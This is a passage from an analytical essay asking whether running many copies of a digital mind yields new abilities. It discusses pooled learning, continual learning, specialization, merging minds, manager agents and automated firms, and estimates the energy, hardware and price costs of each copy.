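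Sotala replies that organizations lack several advantages a digital mind could have. They can add people to think in parallel, but they cannot speed up any one line of thought. Peer review may correct individual biases, but working in a group introduces others, such as groupthink. An organization cannot give its members new mental modules, the specialized parts of a mind that handle tasks such as recognizing faces. Organizations also tend to become less efficient as they grow, and small interest groups can take over their goals. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* similarly notes that an individual human cannot easily be separated into cognitive modules.

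Most of these differences come from speed or editing rather than copying. An owner who copies a mind without making it faster or changing its design gets an organization with many of the same limits as human organizations. Miles explains one of these limits by comparing a slow internet connection with a disk sent through the mail. The disk may deliver far more data per day, but the first piece takes days to arrive. Organizations likewise do a huge amount of work but react slowly, and copies running at human speed could not react faster than a person.

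Copies might still have some advantages over employees. Sotala attributes many misunderstandings to people attaching the same words to different concepts. Copies would have closely matching concepts, so they would misunderstand each other less. This would make them a better-run organization, which is a kind of improvement Bach allows. His claim seems about right for copying alone, but it is much less convincing for digital minds that are also faster than people or have new mental abilities.

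### Whether human-level minds have a ceiling

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind could be as far above people as people are above dogs. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his answer to the suggestion that parts of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. If we lack speed or memory, he argues, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." In his view, brains and computers are already universal, meaning that with enough time and memory they can carry out any computation that another computer can.

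In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch extends this argument to special faculties. If some part of the brain gave its owner an ability that other people lacked, a device that computed the same signals could give it to anyone. He concludes that people and AGI have the same range of abilities and would differ only in speed and memory.

If Deutsch is right, strong superhumanity does not exist, so a group of copies cannot fall short of it, and copies can add memory and speed up work that can be divided. His thesis also implies that copying would not widen the range of what a mind can understand, because one person already has the full range. The whole gain would be in what the mind can do in a practical amount of time. That gain can still be large, and by the definition used here it can count as a new ability.

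Universality is a weak guarantee, though. A million people each doing one arithmetic operation a second could in principle carry out Deep Blue's calculations by hand, but each second of the machine's work would take them more than three hours. They would also need someone to give them the program, because being able to follow any program does not mean they could write a good one.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubts that people can extend the memory and speed of their brains at will. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that only a machine with infinite memory is universal. A limit on memory restricts which theories a mind can entertain, so a difference in quantity can act like a difference in quality. The same reader adds that people cannot wipe and reload their brains, and may be stuck with built-in ways of perceiving the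 world. These objections leave Deutsch's thesis unproved and too uncertain to support the case for copying on its own.

A more modest reply to the dog argument is that a human-level mind can write down what it has learned and explain a theory to another mind. A dog can do neither, so a thousand years of its thinking leaves very little to build on. Yudkowsky points out that people have achieved all the technological progress in recorded history with essentially the same kind of brain. Nobody in ancient Egypt could have designed a computer chip, and the engineers who eventually did had far more knowledge and tools but no better brains.

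Human-level copies would already be past that threshold. History cannot rule out higher thresholds, but it does show that a human-level mind can reach insights that were once far beyond it, a possibility the dog argument excludes.

### What human groups have achieved

Writers on both sides cite the same chess game. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played one move a day against "the World", a team that anyone could join by voting online. Kasparov won, and Miles takes the game as evidence that people often cannot combine their intelligence into something much greater. Nielsen (2007), in *Kasparov versus the World*, is impressed by how well the team played. The average voter was vastly weaker than Kasparov, and on one occasion 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. Yet Kasparov said that he did not have a decisive advantage until after move 51, and that no other game had taken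 so much of his energy. He could also read much of the team's discussion as he played.

An earlier world team had lost badly to another former champion, Anatoly Karpov. Nielsen attributes the difference to better coordination, above all by Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion. She gathered the best analysis from the team's forum and from strong players elsewhere into a public tree of moves and replies. From move 10 to move 50, the team always played the move she recommended.

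Some chess players who commented on the essay gave the crowd less credit. One argued that a day per move removes much of Kasparov's usual advantage, and that Krush and a few grandmasters did the important work. But he would also have bet on three grandmasters clearly weaker than Kasparov to beat him under these rules if they analyzed together, so even on his account a small group can play better than its best member.

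Genewein and colleagues observe that a research institution can solve interdisciplinary problems that no single polymath could. They also note that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with all the relevant textbooks. He may have had the decisive insight himself, but many others supplied the mathematics and measurements he used and gave him time to think.

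These groups were made up of different people, so they are imperfect evidence about copies. A thousand clones of one researcher would lack a university's variety of training. But the examples do refute the claim that a group can never do what none of its members could do alone.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Are corporations superintelligent* distinguishes minds that merely run in parallel from minds whose work is organized. The commenter sees no reason why human-level minds, organized cleverly enough, could not imitate a greater mind. Vinge's description of strong superhumanity is consistent with this, since he thought such an intelligence would probably be a "Society of Mind" with some very competent components.

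The skeptical argument is right that copying a mind does not change it. The argument also holds for a group when a problem needs a step that no member could take, even with the others' notes, or when each step must wait for the one before. If success depends on choosing an unfamiliar idea, more copies help only if a member or an outside test can recognize that the idea is good. The argument fails when the work divides into pieces that the copies can manage, or when the copies can build on one another's discoveries. Human-level minds have made progress in physics in both ways, which a pack of dogs could not do.

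## The view that the gain depends on how the copies are joined

On the third view of copying, whether copies gain new abilities depends on how they share what they learn. Copies of a digital mind start with the same knowledge but no shared way of adding to it. If one of a thousand copies works out how to solve a problem, the other 999 know no more than before until they receive the solution. Physicists, by comparison, can build on one another's discoveries because they have journals, students and conferences.

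Genewein and colleagues treat large collectives of AI systems as one of four possible routes from AGI to ASI. The others are larger models, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves AI. The number of available copies may not limit such collectives. If hardware and algorithms kept improving and spending kept growing at the past decade's pace for another ten years, effective computing power would grow ten-billion-fold. For each instance that runs today, there could then be more instances than there are people. The table lists what might join these instances together.

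| Mechanism | What it requires | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled learning | Identical weights and fast links between computers | Each copy learns only from its own experience |
| Learning after release | Notes that other copies can find and use, or a safe way to keep updating the weights | Copies repeat one another's discoveries and mistakes |
| Specialization | Different instructions, tools or training | All the copies have the same strengths and blind spots |
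| Merging | A format in which one mind's memories make sense to another | Knowledge spreads only as fast as copies can explain it |
| Coordination | Something that divides the work and keeps track of it | Copies duplicate work or leave gaps |
| Selection of results | A way to recognize the best answer | A good answer gets lost among the bad ones |

### Pooled learning

The best-known argument about pooled learning comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) contrasts digital computation with what he calls mortal computation. Digital computers can run exactly the same model on different pieces of hardware, so what the model has learned can outlive any one machine. Making the hardware behave identically takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing.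 Engineers could instead build analog devices that, like brains, use little power and learn to exploit the quirks of their own hardware. But the knowledge in such a device would be useless on any other, and would be lost when the device failed. A new device could acquire it only by learning to imitate the old one's outputs. Hinton compares this to education, which he calls "a slow and painful process".

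Digital copies can learn from each other without imitation. Each copy processes different data and calculates how it would change its weights in response. All the copies then change their weights by the average of these changes.

Suppose a program predicts how many minutes a taxi ride will take by multiplying the distance in kilometers by a weight, which starts at 2. Two copies each get data from one ride. They learn by changing the weight by a tenth of the error times the distance.

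| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Ride it sees | 1 km in 4 minutes | 2 km in 6 minutes |
| Its prediction | 1 × 2 = 2 minutes | 2 × 2 = 4 minutes |
| Error | 2 minutes too low | 2 minutes too low |
| Change it proposes | 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Weight after averaging | 2 + 0.3 = 2.3 | 2 + 0.3 = 2.3 |

Copy A has never seen the longer ride, but its prediction for that ride has improved from 4 minutes to 4.6. Copy B's prediction for the shorter ride has likewise improved. Large networks do the same with billions or trillions of weights and repeat the exchange many times.

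The new weight is the same one a single copy would have reached by looking at both rides and averaging the two changes itself. So one copy with the same data and enough time could learn everything the copies learn by pooling. But ten thousand copies can read in a month what one copy would need more than 800 years to read. By the definition used here, this can produce new abilities, since waiting 800 years for one copy to learn them is impractical. Hinton says pooling is why models such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

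Hinton often compares this exchange with speech. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes. A summary of his argument by Stellar Moments puts a spoken sentence at about 100 bits. At one sentence every five seconds, a person would need about 1,600 years to speak a trillion bits. The summary gives a lower figure of a billion bits for the digital exchange, which is still ten million times as much as the sentence. The abstract of a 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, describes digital minds as "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

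These figures measure the size of the message, not the amount of knowledge in it. If a copy discovers that a bridge is closed, it can tell the others in one sentence, and spreading the discovery over a trillion weight changes adds no knowledge. Pooling helps most with knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as how to recognize a face or judge whether a paragraph reads well. People pass on this kind of knowledge slowly, through years of practice and correction.

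Pooling also works only under certain conditions, the first being that the networks' weights must match. Two separately trained networks might both recognize animals and cars. But where one has a unit that responds to fur, the other may have a unit that responds to wheels, and the average of the two may do neither job well.

The copies must also synchronize often. Suppose A and B each study their own ride until they can predict it perfectly. A ends up with a weight of 4 and B with a weight of 3. Their average is 3.5, but the weight that best fits both rides, measured by squared error, is 3.2. Averaging does little harm here, but averaging large networks whose weights have become very different can produce a network that is worse than either.

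Averaging also weakens rare lessons. If only one copy in a thousand learns something, averaging cuts its proposed change to a thousandth of its size. Repetition can make up for this in training, where the same patterns recur in different data, but averaging is a poor way to spread a discovery that one copy makes once.

### Learning after release

The pooling that Hinton describes happens mainly in training. A company with millions of users could in principle let its model learn from all their conversations at once. But the weights of most released models stay fixed, so what one copy discovers at work reaches the others through written notes or shared files, or when the company trains the next version.

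Suppose a copy that maintains a company's software finds that a test fails every Monday because a backup is running. It can write this in a file that later copies read before they start. This works if the copy realizes the fact is worth recording and if later copies find the note and trust it. An incorrect note will mislead every copy that reads it. The file also grows, and a copy that must read ten thousand notes before each job may overlook the one that matters.

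Notes convey facts better than skills. A beginner can learn from a chess book that controlling the center is important, but reading this doesn't give them a grandmaster's skill. Similarly, a copy that has become good at a kind of negotiation over hundreds of attempts may be unable to write down what it now does differently. If its weights never changed, the improvement disappears when the conversation ends unless someone saves a snapshot of the copy's state.

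Continual learning would solve this by changing the weights as the model works. The main technical obstacle is that networks tend to forget what they learned earlier. Suppose copy A moves to the countryside, where a kilometer takes one minute. Training on the new rides pulls its single weight towards 1 and ruins its predictions for the city. A large network has room to store both patterns, but new training can still overwrite weights that older skills depend on. Engineers avoid much of this in ordinary training by mixing all the material together, but a mind that learns as it works has to take its experiences in the order they come.

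There are practical obstacles too. Companies test a model before they release it, so a model that changed every day would need daily testing. Some users would teach it falsehoods on purpose. Something it learned from one customer's confidential files might also turn up in another customer's conversation.

Narrow versions of continual learning already work. In 2025 Cursor, which makes a program for writing code, described how it retrained, several times a day, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using records of which suggestions people had accepted. This is pooled learning after release, since each user's copy benefits from other users' choices. It suits the task because users give clear feedback on each suggestion almost immediately. A copy that spends a week on a research project gets far less feedback, and that feedback is much harder to interpret. General-purpose models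 in 2026 still rely mostly on notes and on new releases. Frequent releases shorten the wait, but they do not let a copy pass on a skill within hours of learning it.

### Specialization

A thousand copies of Ana, the lawyer in the earlier example, would all be good at contracts but would tend to overlook the same kinds of clause. The easiest way to make copies differ is to give them different instructions. One copy of a language model can draft a contract while another looks for loopholes in it. Their weights remain identical, so they can swap roles at any time and any later update works for both. But instructions can only draw on what is already in the weights, so telling a copy that it is a geologist does not teach it geology.

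Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrow material, can add knowledge and skill. A company might fine-tune some copies on genetics and others on its own software. Sotala imagines digital minds that package a skill as a module and pass it to others. In the extreme case, which he takes from Bostrom, a whole population could rely on a few shared modules for nearly all its skills and learn very little individually. Engineers can already make something like these modules by training a small set of extra weights that attaches to an unchanged model. Copies of that model can then load or remove the extra weights as needed.

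Specialization makes it harder for copies to pool what they learn. Once the genetics copies and the software copies have different weights, an update that helps one group may be useless or harmful to the other. Each group can still average updates among its own members. A designer has to decide how many groups to have, because more groups mean deeper expertise but less experience for each group to learn from.

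It is unclear how much the specialists would gain in return. A network of limited size trained on both English and DNA may use its weights for thousands of small facts about English before it learns a rare but important pattern in DNA. A network trained only on DNA would avoid this problem. But larger general models have often outperformed specialists, and training in one field can improve reasoning in another.

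The two needs may not conflict very much, because storing facts takes few resources. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Deutsch, makes this point in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay on companies staffed by AI. He expects copies to differ mostly in their function, complex skills and tacit knowledge, meaning what people know how to do but cannot easily explain. He notes that Llama-7B, a small open model, already contains more knowledge about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert has. A future plumbing model could keep its knowledge of physics using few extra resources, much as each cell in the body carries the whole genome but uses only part of it.

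### Merging minds and memories

In the skeptics' example of general relativity, one mind had to hold all the necessary ideas. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, propose to solve this problem by joining minds. Their example is an economist and a physicist whose fields share some hidden pattern. The two could in principle find it by talking, but they would first have to know which parts of their knowledge were worth explaining. If one mind had access to both their memories, it might notice the pattern without anyone having known to look for it.

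The halves of the human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibers. When surgeons cut these fibers, they can create two separate minds in one head, each with its own knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola use this as their model and reason that connecting two brains might do the reverse. The joined brain would know what both people knew, but would probably have only one focus of attention, which would be a disadvantage if there were a lot of separate work to do.

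They therefore prefer to have several trains of thought share one store of memories. If memory works as it does in the brain, this means combining the changes each train of thought makes to the synapses, the connections between neurons. The proposal closely resembles Hinton's averaging of weight changes.

The hardware for joining living brains is a long way off. Sotala and Valpola cite an implant with 96 electrodes, and they think merging would need at least millions of connections. Uploading would remove this problem. If two minds were emulations on the same computer, a programmer could connect neurons between them as easily as within one of them. Sotala and Valpola call this "a more straightforward computer science problem".

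The programmer would still have to know which neurons to connect. Each region of the cortex learns from experience what the signals from neighboring regions mean, so Bob's signals would at first be noise to Albert. Sotala and Valpola expect a similar period of adjustment to an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain, to take at least days and more likely months or years. An upload running at high speed could adjust sooner. Sotala and Valpola also suggest a standard interface, which each mind would learn once and could then use with strangers, as people do with a common language.

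Two copies of Ana would be much easier to merge than Albert and Bob, because at the moment of copying every signal means the same thing in both. But merging them would probably still be harder than pooling the learning of identical artificial networks. Engineers designed the training of artificial networks so that averaging makes sense, and the copies average their changes after each small step. Uploads would learn by whatever rules brains use, and might go whole days between merges. If a programmer averaged the changes from two copies that had spent the day differently, Ana might remember both days only faintly. Adding the changes would keep each at full strength, but they might interfere wherever both copies had altered the same synapses. Nobody knows how well either method would work.

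Sotala and Valpola suggest that uploads could find out through experiments on copies like those Shulman describes. They also list reasons why minds might refuse to merge. Two minds that both want to promote communism might discover after merging that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Other minds might have secrets or regard merging as death. An enemy could also create a mind with a hidden flaw and offer it as a partner. Most of these reasons would apply less to copies of one mind, at least until their experiences changed them.

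Merging would also address some of Hanson's doubts about cooperation. Copies that shared memories would know which of them was doing each part of a task, and if they had become a single mind, they would have no separate interests to pursue at the group's expense. Because these would be advantages in a competitive economy, Sotala and Valpola expect minds that care little about their individual identity to spread. They compare such minds to bacteria, which readily take in useful genes from one another.

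### Directing copies and selecting results

Copies that keep separate memories need another way to divide the work. In the simplest arrangement, one copy acts as manager. It splits the task, starts other copies with their own instructions, and combines the results. Because the manager has the same weights as the workers, it manages well only if its training taught it to. A model trained only to work alone may be excellent at research but bad at delegating it.

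Developers can train this skill directly. The Chinese company Moonshot did so with Kimi K2.5, a model it released in January 2026 with a feature called Agent Swarm. During training, the model could start copies of itself to work on parts of a task. Moonshot rewarded it for good final results and updated the manager's weights but not the workers'. If both had changed at once, it would have been hard to tell whether a failure came from a bad plan or bad work.

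Moonshot found that a model in this position tends to do everything itself, one step after another. It therefore gave an extra reward for starting copies in parallel early in training, then phased this reward out so that the model would not split up tasks needlessly. It also judged speed by the slowest copy at each stage. Suppose three copies need 5, 6 and 20 steps. The stage takes 20 steps, and starting another ten copies on the short parts would save no time. If the manager can divide the long part into two of 10 steps each, the stage takes half as long.

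Moonshot reported that the trained model could direct up to 100 copies and finish some tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The speedup was much smaller than the number of copies, probably because much of the work had to wait for other work to finish. Both figures are maximums, so little can be inferred from them about a typical task. Training teaches the manager how to divide work but doesn't add to the workers' knowledge.

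The manager must also choose among the copies' results. A proof checker, a software test or a vote among the copies can help, but these methods differ greatly in reliability.

### Patel's automated firm

Patel's essay describes what all these mechanisms might achieve together in future systems that can do basically anything a person can. He developed the essay with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and writes that he is only 25% sure it roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work. He thinks most people underestimate such systems because they imagine one very smart assistant and overlook what many copies could do as a group.

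His example is a version of Google in which AIs do all the work. The company could run a million copies of its best engineers, including their judgment and tacit knowledge. It could also copy whole teams, assigning a thousand copies of one successful team to a thousand projects. Copies of an AI chief executive, modeled on Google's Sundar Pichai, would replace its 30,000 middle managers. They could review every change to the software and answer every customer, all following one plan.

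A central AI that Patel calls "mega-Sundar" would direct the firm. It would send out smaller, specialized copies and take back what they learned, through written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal signals, or precise edits to its weights. Patel suggests Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for this role, since a single good decision could be worth billions. The central AI could simulate a thousand strategies before choosing one.

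Patel thinks automated firms would differ most from human firms in how they evolve. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market, and answers that corporations consist of people, whom nobody can copy. An automated firm could copy its staff, habits and institutional knowledge together, try out variations and expand the ones that did best. This applies Shulman's idea of breeding superorganisms to whole organizations, and it could produce firms that do things the original could not.

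The essay is useful because it separates copying from what happens afterwards. The million engineers are the same case as Hanson's copied lawyers and require nothing new except a sufficiently good AI. The claims about mega-Sundar require much more. Suppose a million copies each write one report a day, and each report takes a minute to read. One day's reports would take nearly two years to read without a break. To keep up, the central AI would have to think roughly 700 times as fast as that reader, or give most of the reading to other copies and see only their summaries. Patel complains that a human chief executive gets only filtered reports, but a central AI would have the same problem unless it could read very fast or read many reports at once.

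Copies might reduce this problem by exchanging internal signals directly, which Patel predicts would lead to "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". But specialized copies would have different weights, and the more they specialized, the less their internal signals would match. In a footnote, Patel also considers whether firms might prefer copies to communicate in words or similar symbols, because having to be brief forces a mind to turn information into insight. Neil Lawrence similarly argues that slow human communication has benefits.

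Patel also expects no conflict within the firm between what employees want and what the company needs. Hanson's objections to Shulman apply here, since specialized copies might come to want different things. Patel does see a conflict between AI managers who know everything about the firm and human shareholders who know almost nothing.

Easier internal communication should make firms larger, but he does not expect one firm to absorb the whole economy. Following Branwen, he argues that any internal plan needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide in a market. Without one, a company of copies could carry out a mistaken plan very efficiently, with every copy in agreement. This is the selection problem on the scale of a company. Profits are a slow test, and they may do little to identify which of ten thousand simultaneous decisions was the bad one.

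### Whether the mechanisms will come of themselves

A supporter of copying might answer that joining the copies well is just an engineering problem. Companies would have strong reasons to solve it, and some of the methods are already routine. Pooled learning is an ordinary part of training large models, and shared notes and manager agents require little more than software. The copies could work on the remaining problems themselves. Any solution would also spread quickly, because a firm that found a good way to organize a hundred copies could reproduce the arrangement for the cost of the hardware.

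This is a good argument about instructions, notes and delegation, because anyone can try a new arrangement of copies in an afternoon and keep it if it works. The argument is weaker for continual learning. Researchers have known since the 1980s that neural networks forget old skills as they learn new ones, and despite decades of strong incentives, they have not found a general solution. Merging uploads is even more uncertain because there are no uploads to experiment on.

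Engineering also cannot remove every limit. If two copies draw opposite conclusions, a fast connection lets them share their conclusions but does not show which is right. If the only way to test a theory is a ten-year experiment, the copies have to wait ten years too.

The reply also assumes the main point. If copies need these mechanisms to gain new abilities, then a forecast of what copies will do has to include a forecast of the mechanisms. The copies and the mechanisms can arrive at different times. A company with a human-level AI and enough computers could start a million copies within hours, but on the first day it would have only existing methods of joining them. The copies might then invent better ones. Single copies could solve some problems alone, and early improvements would help with later ones. But where the research itself needed good teamwork, the copies would have to begin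 without the tools they were trying to build. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question whether bottlenecks on the way from AGI to ASI will be negligible or substantial.

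## How far digital minds are free of food, space and rest

Running a million copies of a digital mind takes electricity and chips. According to Sotala, hardware limits a population of digital minds much as food and medicine limit a human one. Most arguments for copying assume that this limit is loose. Hanson's argument requires a copy to cost far less than a lawyer earns, and Genewein and colleagues imagine running millions or billions of copies. Recent measurements make it possible to estimate what one copy uses.

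### Electricity in place of food

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly as much as a bright LED bulb. The physicist Lawrence Krauss used a similar figure to argue that thinking machines were a long way off. He estimated that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of all the power humanity uses, and that matching the brain's efficiency would take about 120 years of ordinary progress.

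Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, replies that such estimates depend almost entirely on how many operations per second one assumes the brain performs. Krauss's figure implies about 4 × 10²⁰, while the median of the estimates that AI Impacts collected is 10¹⁸. On an efficient graphics chip of the time, 10¹⁸ operations per second would take about 40 megawatts. That is 250,000 times less than Krauss's figure, but still as much power as two million brains use.

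Sandberg also doubts that an AI would need to repeat the brain's work. A person takes about an hour to add up a thousand numbers and uses a whole brain throughout, but a computer takes microseconds because it adds them directly. Thinking can be done on 20 watts, since the brain does it, but an AI built from scratch might need far more or far less. An upload can't avoid the brain's work as easily, because it works by reproducing what neurons do.

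Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a direct measurement for language models. The test replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many a computer system can serve at once without falling below a set speed. The chipmaker NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system served 61,400 agents per megawatt at 30 tokens per second, or about 16 watts per agent. All were instances of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model. NVIDIA's older H200 served 2,600 agents per megawatt, or about 385 watts each, though Artificial Analysis configured that system itself and thinks better settings might improve the result.

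These figures cover only the graphics chips and their memory. If cooling, networking and other processors doubled the total, each agent would use about 33 watts, which would cost $29 a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The brain has overheads too, since it accounts for only about a fifth of the body's resting energy use. Keeping a 20-watt brain alive therefore takes about 100 watts.

In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta argues on philosophical grounds that digital minds will always be at a disadvantage here, because digital computing is inherently less efficient than computing that exploits the particular material it runs on. An arm used for signaling carries one bit if only "up" and "down" count, and much more if every angle has its own meaning, though the receiver will sometimes misread it. Brains exploit the chemistry of living cells in a similar way,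 and most of their signaling consists of local reactions that use little energy. Digital computers give up these savings so that the same software can run on any suitable machine. Chirimuuta infers that brain-like ability probably requires living tissue or a dramatic breakthrough in other materials.

The first part of this argument is convincing. A code that exploits the quirks of one object is hard to transfer to another, so a mind that is meant to be copied can't easily use one. This is also why the knowledge in Hinton's "mortal" computers is lost when the hardware dies. The inference about brain-like ability is a weaker objection to copying, because a machine may be able to do a person's work without working the way a brain does.

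Chirimuuta quotes a comparison of a brain, which uses 17 watts, with a computing cluster that uses 2 megawatts, but a cluster can run many copies. At NVIDIA's rate, graphics chips drawing 2 megawatts would serve about 123,000 agents, and the same power would support a similar number of brains, about 118,000. The agents lack much of the robustness and adaptability that Chirimuuta has in mind, but electricity is a minor cost for the work they can do.

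### Chips and memory in place of living space

Copies need no housing, but each takes up computer memory. Copies of a language model can share one set of weights, so a computer can load the weights once and use them for thousands of conversations. Each conversation needs only its own working memory, the KV cache described earlier.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives figures for running Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot, on racks of 72 NVIDIA chips. The model has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. One GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, so it would hold 26 copies if each copy needed its own weights. If the copies share one set of weights, 12.9 terabytes remain for working memory. A conversation of 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 words, needs 0.28 gigabytes, so the rack can hold about 46,000 such conversations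 at once.

However, the rack cannot keep 46,000 copies busy. Epoch AI estimates that in practice the rack can generate about 400,000 tokens per second, enough for about 11,000 copies at a comfortable reading speed of 35 tokens per second. Longer conversations reduce the number of copies much further, because each needs more memory and more calculation for every new token. The last column of the table divides Epoch AI's estimates of total output by 35 tokens per second. It covers the 3.4 million NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

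| Text each copy is working with | Working memory per copy | Copies that fit in one rack's memory | Copies all these chips could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 0.28 GB | 46,000 | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 0.88 GB | 14,700 | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 4.5 GB | 2,900 | 14 million |

Coding agents often work with more than 100,000 tokens, so the bottom row applies to a copy in the middle of a long project. A copy with a long memory takes up about 40 times as much hardware as one answering a short question.

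Sharing weights also saves time. The chips must read the weights from memory to write each token, but they can then apply them to many conversations at once. In Epoch AI's idealized calculation, a rack serving 100 copies takes 0.92 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for each, and a rack serving 869 copies takes 1.3 seconds. That is nearly nine times as much work in about 40% more time. Beyond that point the processors have no spare capacity, and each additional copy slows down the others.

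All of this depends on the copies having identical weights. If each copy learned on the job by changing its own weights, the rack could again hold only 26 of them. Continual learning could therefore require far more hardware when copies learn separately than when they pool what they learn. The small add-on sets of weights described earlier would avoid much of this extra hardware.

Uploads could not share so easily, because an upload's memories are in its synapses and two copies would start to differ at once. They would also need far more computation. Sotala reports an estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom that running one upload in real time would most likely take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations per second. A GB300 rack peaks at about 10¹⁸, using very low-precision arithmetic that may be too crude for simulating neurons. At the bottom of the range, one upload would fill a rack that can serve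 about 4,100 DeepSeek agents, and the rack's graphics chips would use as much power as 3,400 brains. At the top, one upload would need ten million racks, but NVIDIA had sold only 48,000 racks of these types by the end of 2025.

For language models, buying the hardware costs far more than running it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If half of its power reached graphics chips like those in NVIDIA's test, the center could serve about 31 million DeepSeek agents. Each would need about $1,240 of buildings and equipment. With that spread over five years, an agent would cost about $280 a year, including a tenth for operation. Customers pay more because hardware is sometimes idle and the company must recover training costs and make a profit.

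### Fresh starts in place of sleep

A digital mind that never sleeps can work all 8,760 hours of a year, more than four times as many as a full-time employee works. A language model's weights are also the same after a billion conversations as before the first. Within a single conversation, however, performance can decline as the text gets longer. The model has to pick out what matters from all the earlier text, including its own mistakes and abandoned plans.

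Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, hid a fact in a text and asked language models about it in different words. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the questions correctly when the text was short, but 69.7% when it was 32,000 tokens long. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same instructions either all at once or spread over several messages. Spreading them out lowered the models' scores by an average of 39%. The models tended to guess too early and then stick to the guess. When the researchers put the pieces together in a single new message, the models did nearly as well as they had with the original instructions.

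Newer models can handle much longer texts. One user, cited by the blog gu-log, observed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 78% accuracy at a million tokens. The same user found that GPT-5.4 did worse on long texts than the earlier GPT-5.2, so improvement may not be steady. One user's observations are weak evidence, and the 78% score is not comparable with those from *NoLiMa*, which used a different test.

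The usual remedy is to end a long session and have a new copy continue from a summary of the work so far. This takes very little computing. In Epoch AI's idealized calculation, a rack needs about a millisecond to read 8,000 tokens. The new copy also needs fewer computing resources to run than the old one, because it has less text to keep in memory.

Shulman's rested upload follows the same principle, but when restored it would still have decades of memories and would lose only the hours since the snapshot. A restarted language model keeps its general knowledge but loses everything it knew about the job except what is in the summary.

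An upload that studied a case and slept before the snapshot would also start every task rested and well informed. A language model cannot easily do the same because its knowledge of the case is in the same text that slows it down, and saving and restoring the KV cache brings back the clutter too. Current models can start afresh from a summary instead, so writing good summaries serves part of the purpose that sleep serves for people. If a coding agent has tried three ways of fixing a bug, and its summary lists them but leaves out why the second failed, its replacement may spend an hour trying the second one again.

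### The price of a copy over time

Copies that are too expensive today may soon be affordable. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per question when it scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science, and by mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for 0.04 cents (Tabarrok 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*). According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the price of AI has fallen four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing.

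Genewein and colleagues prefer a more cautious figure for the underlying cost of computing. They estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much hardware performance as the year before, and that better algorithms make a model of fixed ability about three times as efficient to run. Together these would cut costs 4.5-fold a year, which they round down to fourfold. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten.

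These projections are about doing today's work more cheaply. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that much useful work may require more advanced AI, which may need much more computing. In a contest such as cybersecurity, attackers and defenders might both respond to lower prices by running more copies, so neither side would save money.

Other ways of measuring prices give much smaller declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracks the posted prices of 3,208 models from 86 providers and finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by about half per year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because models that reason at length use more tokens, which canceled out the lower price per token. Zhu's index follows the wider market, while Roodman looks for the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model could therefore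 see prices fall much faster than they do in Zhu's index.

The newest abilities may even be getting more expensive. The philosopher Toby Ord examines this possibility in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using data from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a person. Ord divides the cost of running a model on a task by the number of hours a person would need for it, which gives an hourly rate that can be compared with a wage.

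| Worker | Hourly rate on tasks that suit it | Hourly rate near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | About $120 | About $120 |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 on 90-minute tasks |

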